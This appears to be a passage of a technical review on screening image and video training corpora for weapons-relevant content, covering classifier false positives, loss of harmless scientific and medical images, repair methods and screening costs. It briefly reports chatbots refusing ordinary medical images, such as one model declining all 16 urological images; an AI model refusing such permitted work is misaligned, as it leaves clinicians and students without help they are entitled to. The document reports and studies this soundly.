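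These figures rely on software's guesses about people's sex and age. They also don't prove that CLIP reacts to the people themselves. Some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions, though the dataset loses the same pictures either way.

The audit also found explicit material that DataComp's builders had missed when they ran NSFW classifiers on the images and text. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites of about 400,000 of the remaining image-text pairs and read the text of the roughly 4,100 that came from sites classified as NSFW. They found 211 pairs with sexually explicit text, and estimate that the full pool of 12.8 billion contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million. With only 211 cases, the 95% range should be somewhat wider, at about 5.8 to 7.7 million. The true number is probably higher, because the team checked only English text from those sites and didn't look at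 the images.

DataComp's filters removed a lot of harmless material and left in millions of explicit captions. Two different filters made these errors, but a single classifier can make both.

### Artworks and everyday photographs

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three nudity classifiers on works of art and on pornography. The table shows the share of each that the classifiers flagged.

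| Classifier | Contemporary art censored online | Nudes from WikiArt | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Bumble's Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues counted all the art as safe. Bumble's detector, one of those used on MONET, flagged the least art, but it also missed 28% of the pornography. The team concludes that it is less likely to flag nudity, and no better at recognising art. The contemporary works are an unusually hard test because online platforms had already censored all 143 of them.

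Filters can also wrongly flag ordinary photographs. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on photographs, treating all of the photographs as safe. The table shows the share wrongly flagged. The photographs of men and women come from a web dataset, and those without people come from a separate collection.

| Classifier | No people | Men | Women |
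|---|---|---|---|
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.01% | 0.7% | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.1% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| NSFW-CNN, a conventional image network | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's detector flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people. A developer who tested it only on such pictures would think it almost perfect. In a second set of photographs, 5% of those showing women were flagged, so the rate also depends on where the pictures come from. Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, and NVIDIA's default of 0.5 would flag more pictures.

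Some of the mistakes are hard to explain. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged sausages and doughnuts, and NSFW-CNN often flagged people eating and close-ups of hands. Flagging hands is a problem because they appear in many photographs of practical work.

The share of a filter's removals that are harmless also depends on how common the target is, so these tests don't show it. *DiffusionDB* (2022) presents a collection of AI-generated images from a service that prohibited NSFW content. The team checked 5,000 of the images by hand and found that their detector had caught 97% of the NSFW ones, but that about two thirds of the images it flagged were harmless.

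### Medical, scientific and news images

Most evidence on medical photographs comes from individual cases. *'There Is No Standard'* (Pulitzer Center, 2023) reports that two Guardian journalists tested commercial moderation tools on a US National Cancer Institute picture of a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for "raciness", Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity", and Microsoft's rated it sexually explicit with 82% confidence. A few examples can't establish an error rate, and the companies may have changed their tools since.

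Some filters remove clinical images because their policies require it. Xu and colleagues include scars, skin lesions and accident injuries in SafeVision's "grotesque" category, so even if the model made no mistakes, it would remove many of the pictures in a dermatology textbook. Song and colleagues, by contrast, exempt medical illustrations, anatomical charts and health education from their nudity rules. A weapons policy would need a similar exemption for general science teaching.

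Chatbots often refuse medical images, but this is weak evidence about corpus filters. *An Exploratory Study* tested four chatbots, in the versions available in May 2025, on 16 urological images. Gemini declined all of them, Copilot declined four, and ChatGPT and Grok declined none. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* reports an older test in which GPT-4V answered 28 of 52 questions about tissue images when given no clinical background, and 47 when given it. Its refusals sometimes told the user to consult a medical professional, which suggests they came more from caution about giving medical advice than from a judgement that the image was harmful.

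Google's safety ratings support this reading. In *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance*, the risk rating was "negligible" in every harm category for more than 99% of 1,026 medical questions with images, although the model left many questions unanswered. The accompanying text probably helped by making the medical purpose clear.

Gore filters can also block natural history images. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which used picture collections from emotion research, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked images of predators eating prey, as well as images of accident victims and corpses. GPT-4.1 blocked only nudity and sexual images. The paper doesn't report what share of harmless images either model blocked.

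There seem to be no published false positive rates for laboratory teaching, safety training or news photographs. The closest evidence for news is the DataComp audit, in which popular US and British news sites passed the CLIP filter more often than average, but the broader category of news and media sites passed less often. These results are little evidence of how a safety filter would perform, because it would be more likely to flag pictures of war, much as Q16 flagged harmless pictures of weapons in ImageNet.

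### What a weapons-procedure filter would probably remove

Without a direct test, we can only infer the likely losses from what a hazardous procedure looks like. It would probably share equipment, diagrams and vocabulary with school and university chemistry, microbiology teaching, and instructions for industrial processes. Farming guides on pesticides and fertilisers could also cause false alarms, as could training in radiation safety or protective clothing. Losing the safety material would be particularly unfortunate, because it explains the same hazards to prevent accidents.

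A filter with a low overall false positive rate could still remove a large share of the harmless images about chemistry, microbiology, industry and farming. Suppose a corpus has a billion images, 10 million of which are about these subjects. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the corpus, it removes a million harmless images. If 80% of those come from the 10 million, these subjects lose 8% of their images. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the corpus and the same share came from these subjects, they would lose 80%.

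A developer should therefore measure false positives separately for each neighbouring subject. This is much easier than measuring recall, because harmless textbook figures and training slides are plentiful and people can label them without seeing anything hazardous.

### Does the trained model get worse?

There seems to be no published comparison of how well models trained with and without a visual weapons filter handle scientific figures or medical images, so the size of any loss is unknown. Experiments on image generators show that filtering can also impair how models draw things the filter did not target. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, researchers removed images of children from the training data. Models trained on the remaining data had more trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to draw young women when asked for a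 "woman" or "mother".

This happens because the removed pictures also showed other things. A weapons filter that removed many laboratory pictures could similarly leave a model with fewer examples of microscopes or warning labels. But a model that answers questions about images may lose less than one that generates images, because it can also learn about microscopes from text.

The results from text filters are more reassuring, since neither Anthropic nor O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs caused a significant loss in harmless abilities. But a broad test with few questions on a neighbouring subject, such as biology when the filter targets medicine, could easily miss damage to that subject.

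A developer could train two small models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. Testing both on figures from chemistry, biology and medicine could then show what useful images the filter removed.

### Repairing the loss

The most direct fix is to use narrower filters. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but gives no figures for either change. The equivalent for weapons would be to replace a filter for suspicious laboratory work with several for particular hazardous procedures. These would need more expert labels and could miss a procedure that nobody had listed.

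Better labels can reduce false alarms without making a filter miss more of what it should catch. While developing a classifier to check DALL·E 3's output for sexual content, OpenAI used another company's classifier to correct the training labels. On one test, the false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6% with almost no change in recall. On images from an early trial, recall rose from 83.0% to 89.8%.

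Developers can also put harmless images back after training. The model card on Microsoft Azure for Stable Diffusion 2.1 mentions a strict threshold of 0.1 for LAION's NSFW detector. After users complained about version 2.0, the developer loosened the filter and trained the existing model further on the larger dataset. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports better anatomy and hands as a result, though a company's announcement of its own product is weak evidence.

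For a weapons filter, the replacement data could be licensed textbook figures that specialists have checked. These would restore the basics of a subject, but not the variety of images on the web.

Another option is to remove a flagged image and keep its text, provided the text passes its own filter. A model would then still learn the reaction from a chemistry page, but not what the apparatus looks like. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the loss this avoids. It would probably help least with skills that depend on pictures, such as reading a graph or recognising cells under a microscope.

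### Is a small loss acceptable?

OpenAI argues for accepting many false alarms because a developer can always teach a model more later but can't easily make it forget. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an example of teaching a model more later, and the fragility of "unlearning" supports the claim that making a model forget is hard.

Dataset builders also routinely discard far more than 5%. DataComp's CLIP filter drops 70% of the image-text pairs. OpenAI removed nearly a quarter of DALL·E 2's dataset because the images were near-copies of others, and human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the remaining images. A model can evidently do without many images if similar ones remain.

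The argument is weaker when a filter removes most of a subject, because few similar images remain. Developers can also add the missing data later only if somebody notices that it is missing. Users soon complain about badly drawn hands, but they may not notice that a model has become slightly worse at reading diagrams of industrial equipment, or they may notice and not suspect the filter.

If a little extra training can restore the harmless knowledge that an open-weight model lost to filtering, anyone with the right images may be able to restore the hazardous knowledge too.

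Losing a small share of harmless images still seems reasonable when filtering for weapons-relevant procedures, because a missed item could cause severe harm and most of the loss can probably be repaired. But the loss should be small even in the worst-affected subject, not just across the whole corpus. The developer should also store the removed images securely instead of deleting them, so that it can restore the harmless ones when it has a better filter.

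## What does it cost to screen billions of images and millions of video hours?

Running a small guard model over a billion images takes about 20,800 GPU-hours, or $83,000 at the $4 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for OCR. A company training a large model can easily afford that. Screening text costs even less because a keyword list can clear most documents almost for free, and no equivalent exists for images. The scarcest resource is the time of people who can recognise a hazardous procedure.

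### What the text filter did

The best public cost figures for a complete filter come from *Deep Ignorance*. In that paper, O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 500 million text documents, targeting knowledge close to biological weapons work but harmless enough to study openly.

The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which needs only ordinary processors. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the terms from 15,231 relevant research papers, choosing ones that rarely appear in ordinary text. A document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. This cleared 91.6% of the documents meant for the main part of training and 90.6% of those meant for a shorter final part.

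The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. About 74,000 of these came from existing expert-curated collections, mostly of research papers. A language model produced another 64,000 by rewriting some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would also recognise hazardous content in other formats. The remaining 60,000 were web documents that Llama had labelled.

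The keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision on test documents. More than a third of the test documents were on the target topics, so its precision on the real corpus must be much lower.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text. The table shows three of these models. Guessing would score about 25% on each of the two hazard tests.

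| Filter | Documents removed (main part, final part) | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with ModernBERT added in the final part | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filter in the last row halved the multiple-choice score above chance, from 18 to 9 percentage points. On the other test, where the model can't compare the options, hardly any knowledge remained. Using both stages throughout gave similar results. Each row is a single model, so small differences between the filtered models may be noise.

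The keyword list removed a lot of harmless biology, but general knowledge barely changed. In a summary of the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that this made them worry more about filtering too little than too much.

The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one on hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers. *Deep Ignorance* attributes this to the missing knowledge, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the missing information may not be the only cause. Filtering also didn't stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt.

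### Under 1% of the computation, but 18% of the GPU time

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering added at most 0.83% to the computation for training, measured in arithmetic operations on GPUs. Using Llama to label and generate training documents for the classifier took about two thirds of the added computation, and running the classifier over the corpus took most of the rest.

Developers pay for GPU time, and the comparison is quite different by that measure. The filtering run used 80 H100 GPUs for about 1.5 days, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training one model took 15,632 GPU-hours, so filtering used 18% as much GPU time.

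The reason is that each GPU performed only about 7 trillion operations per second while filtering (total operations divided by time), compared with 558 trillion during training. The GPUs may have spent much of the run waiting for documents. A job that runs once for a day and a half is hardly worth optimising, but the same inefficiency would matter for a job a hundred times larger.

The keyword list passed only about one document in twelve to ModernBERT. If run time had grown in proportion to the number of documents, checking all of them with ModernBERT would have taken over 30,000 GPU-hours, about twice as many as training the model took.

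### The cost per image

The table below gives rough costs for screening a billion images, assuming that a GPU costs $4 per hour, a CPU core costs 4 cents per hour, and each measured time was for one GPU.

| Method | Time per image | GPU-hours per billion | Cost per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash | 0.01 s on one core (assumed) | none | $110 |
| CLIP embedding and linear probe | 0.0015 s (estimated) | 430 | $1,700 |
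| LAION NSFW detector | 0.096 s | 26,700 | $107,000 |
| SafeVision-8B, label only | 0.065 s | 18,100 | $72,000 |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 0.075 s | 20,800 | $83,000 |
| SafeVision-8B, label and reason | 0.313 s | 86,900 | $348,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | paid per token | – | $66,000 |
| GPT-4o | paid per token | – | $2.5 million |
| GPT-4V | about 3 s | – | $20 million |

Helff and colleagues measured LlavaGuard's speed on a single A100, an older GPU than the H100. Xu and colleagues reported the times for SafeVision and the LAION detector, averaged over 1,000 images. SafeVision takes about five times as long when it also explains its decision.

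The CLIP estimate comes from counting operations. The image encoder in a common version of CLIP has about 300 million parameters and divides each picture into 257 pieces. Processing a picture takes roughly two operations per parameter per piece, or 150 billion in total. A GPU doing 100 trillion operations per second would need 0.0015 seconds per picture.

LAION's detector is also a small classifier on CLIP embeddings, but its measured time is over 60 times longer. Q16, another CLIP filter, took 0.562 seconds in the same test, almost nine times as long as SafeVision, even though SafeVision has 8 billion parameters. These differences must come mostly from the software. Processing images in large batches should bring CLIP much closer to the estimate, though the GPU use in *Deep Ignorance* suggests it may not get all the way there.

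For the two models priced per token, the table uses average prices from *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) and assumes that an image and a written policy together take 2,000 tokens. At those prices, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite costs 0.007 cents per image and GPT-4o costs 0.25 cents. A small commercial model can therefore cost about as much as a self-hosted guard model.

The table includes GPT-4V for historical reference, at the price Qu and colleagues reported. A year later, GPT-4o cost an eighth as much. These prices date from 2025 or earlier, so the order of magnitude matters more than the exact figures.

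### Downloading, decoding and storage

A developer also has to download the images, store them and decode them into pixels. If an average image takes up 100 kilobytes, a billion images take up 100 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in 22 hours. Storing them at 2 cents per gigabyte per month costs $2,000 a month. The hundredth of a second allowed for a perceptual hash includes decoding the image, so decoding costs at most about $110.

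Real downloads are much slower because the images are spread over millions of websites, but the developer has to download them for training anyway. Screening adds little to these costs if the filter runs while the images are being decoded for another purpose.

Keeping the CLIP embeddings also helps. At 768 numbers per image and two bytes per number, a billion embeddings take up 1.5 terabytes, which costs about $30 a month to store. A new linear probe can then score the whole collection with less than a minute of GPU arithmetic, although reading the embeddings from disk takes longer.

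### The cost per hour of video

One million hours of video, sampled at one frame per second, is 3.6 billion frames. The table shows what it would cost to check each sampled frame with LlavaGuard-0.5B, both for one million hours and for the 13.5 million hours in LAION-BVD, the large public video dataset.

| Frames sampled | GPU-hours per million hours | Cost per million hours | Cost for LAION-BVD |
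|---|---|---|---|
| One per second | 75,000 | $300,000 | $4.1 million |
| One per 10 seconds | 7,500 | $30,000 | $405,000 |
| One per minute | 1,250 | $5,000 | $68,000 |

Sampling one frame every ten seconds captures any step that lasts at least that long, so the tenfold saving looks worthwhile for a first pass. Decoding matters more for video than for images. If one processor core decodes video at ten times normal speed, a million hours take 100,000 core-hours and cost $4,000, close to the cost of checking one frame per minute. At one megabit per second, the files would take up 450 terabytes.

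Levi and colleagues, who work for the brand-safety company Zefr, compared people and AI models on 1,500 social media videos. The test covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and content for children. Reviewers watched no more than the first minute of each video, or at most 25 hours in total, so the last column gives minimum costs.

| Reviewer | F1 | Cost of the test | Minimum cost per million hours |
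|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | $974 | $39 million |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, on a rented A100 | 0.86 | $459 | $18 million |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | $17 million |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | $1.1 million |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, words only | 0.86 | $0.38 | $15,000 |

The human score is biased upward because a senior member of the same team decided which answers were correct. The models probably cost more than necessary, since Levi and colleagues asked about each rule in a separate yes/no question instead of asking about all the rules at once. Llama's cost is surprisingly high for a free model with only 11 billion parameters. Levi and colleagues think this is because the commercial companies run their models on more efficient systems.

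Images and video made up 99% of Flash-Lite's cost. The combined cost of text and transcripts in the last row is therefore about a seventieth of the total, excluding the speech recognition that produced the transcripts. The loss in F1 was small, but for 89% of the risky videos, the reviewers had found signs of risk in more than one form, such as picture and speech. A transcript filter would miss a silent demonstration at a workbench.

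### What a cascade saves

A cascade runs a cheap filter on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first flags. Suppose that a corpus has *N* items and that the three stages cost *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ per item. If the first stage passes on a share *p*₁ of all items, the second stage sees *Np*₁ of them. If it passes on a share *p*₂ of those, the third sees *Np*₁*p*₂. The total cost is

*N*(*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃)

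Suppose a CLIP probe screens a billion images and passes 1% of them to a model at GPT-4o's price, which passes 1% of those to specialists. Suppose also that a specialist needs two minutes per image and earns $100 an hour.

| Stage | Images checked | Cost per image | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 1 billion | $0.0000017 | $1,700 |
| Large VLM | 10 million | $0.0025 | $25,000 |
| Specialists | 100,000 | $3.33 | $333,000 |

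The two automatic stages together cost about $27,000, compared with $2.5 million for running the large model on everything. The specialists account for 93% of the total.

Reviewers let the developer keep the harmless images among the 100,000, at a cost of more than $3 per image kept. Removing all 100,000 would shrink the corpus by only 0.01%, so it would usually be the better choice, unless most of them come from one small subject that the model needs to learn.

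TikTok uses a cascade on its own platform. *Filter-And-Refine* reports that the first stage drops 97.5% of videos and that the whole cascade uses 1.5% of the computation the large model would need to screen every video. These figures don't quite fit together, because the remaining 2.5% of videos should account for about 2.5% of that computation. The remaining videos may be shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different measurements, but the cascade saves a lot of computation either way.

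### What a cascade misses

As with OCR, overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls, each measured on the hazardous images that reach that stage. Two stages with 90% recall each catch 81% of hazardous images, and three catch 73%. To catch 90% with two equally good stages, each needs about 95% recall.

The second stage's recall can be different on the hazardous images that reach it than on hazardous images in general. The two filters in the earlier capture-recapture example each had a recall of 50%, and both did well on labelled diagrams and badly on unlabelled photographs. Most of the hazardous images that reach the second stage are therefore diagrams, so a cascade of the two filters catches 41%, more than the 25% you get by multiplying their recalls. If the two stages were good at different kinds of images, multiplying would overestimate the cascade's recall.

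The first stage deserves the most care because later stages can't recover what it drops. Lowering its threshold raises recall but also raises the cost of later stages. If the CLIP probe in the example sent 5% of images to the large model instead of 1%, running the large model would cost $125,000 instead of $25,000. That is still cheap if it raises recall from 90% to 95%, but a developer can only know whether it does by measuring recall.

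The test in TikTok's paper, for example, provides no information about the videos the first stage dropped, because its 50,000 videos were a random sample of those passed on to the next stage. The paper does acknowledge a risk of missed videos.

### Why images have no keyword list

O'Brien and colleagues could use a keyword list because a technical term looks the same in every document. A hash list of images finds only copies of known images, so it can miss a new drawing of a known procedure, which may not share a single patch of pixels with the earlier one.

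A developer can still run a keyword list on an image's caption, surrounding page and OCR text, which costs almost nothing apart from the OCR. But this can only flag images, not clear them, because an image can show something that the text doesn't mention. The list in *Deep Ignorance* could also clear documents, because they contained only text for a model to learn from.

TikTok's first stage is the closest thing to a visual keyword list. It stores embeddings of known harmful "seed" videos and sends any new video that is similar enough to one of them to the next stage. People choose some of the seeds, and a clustering program finds others. Adding a seed lets the filter catch a new kind of video without retraining.

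The comparison itself would also take little compute for images. Matching a billion stored embeddings against 1,000 seeds takes about 1.5 quadrillion operations, or less than a minute on one GPU. But while TikTok can choose seeds from its many banned videos, somebody would first have to collect examples of weapons-relevant procedures. The text filter also needed collected examples, since its keywords came from thousands of papers that experts had already selected.

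### Compared with the cost of training

Visual screening can take more GPU time than training a small model. One LlavaGuard pass over a billion images, for example, takes more GPU time than O'Brien and colleagues needed to train a text model on 550 billion tokens.

A filter's cost depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to take a smaller share of the computation in larger training runs. Training a hypothetical multimodal model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 8.3 million GPU-hours, or $33 million, if their training run is scaled up in proportion. The table compares this with screening every image or frame with LlavaGuard-0.5B.

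| Material | GPU-hours | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion images | 20,800 | 0.25% |
| OmniCorpus, 8.6 billion images | 179,000 | 2.2% |
| Google's private set, 100 billion pairs | 2.1 million | 25% |
| 1 million video hours, one frame per second | 75,000 | 0.9% |
| LAION-BVD, one frame per second | 1.0 million | 12% |

The shares are somewhat too high, because LlavaGuard's speed is for an A100 and the training time is for H100s, which are faster. For the two largest jobs, a developer would want a cascade, in which a CLIP probe checks everything first and passes on only what it flags to LlavaGuard. If the probe passed on 1%, screening the 100 billion images would take about 64,000 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of training. One screening can also serve every later model that uses the same corpus.

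### Compute, reviewers or labels?

Compute isn't the main obstacle to screening images, but it could become one for a volunteer project or for anyone who wants to run a large model on every second of a large video collection.

Having people review everything a filter flags is far too expensive unless the filter is very precise. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a billion images, specialists would need about 333,000 hours to review those 10 million images at two minutes each, which would cost $33 million at $100 an hour. But a developer can remove flagged images without review and have specialists check only samples.

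The developer needs labels. *Deep Ignorance* used an existing collection of 24,453 papers related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. It cites a cost of over $200,000 for making that collection and its companion datasets and tests. The filtering run used about $11,500 of GPU time at $4 an hour.

An image collection of the same size needn't cost more. If two specialists each spent two minutes per image on 24,453 images, the labelling would take 1,630 hours and cost $163,000 at $100 an hour. Finding that many hazardous images would be harder than labelling them, because a random sample of the web would contain almost none.

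Testing the filter properly is also expensive, because it requires training at least one model with the filter and one without. *Deep Ignorance* did all its pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, about 40 times the cost of its filtering run. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models large enough to show dangerous abilities would have cost too much. A test on images would also need models that can learn a procedure from pictures.

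The cascade above looks cheap partly because it assumes that a CLIP probe can catch 90% of hazardous images while sending only 1% of the corpus to the next stage. Nobody has shown this for weapons-relevant procedures, and testing it requires labelled examples. A developer with $200,000 for a first visual filter should therefore spend most of it on finding and labelling images.
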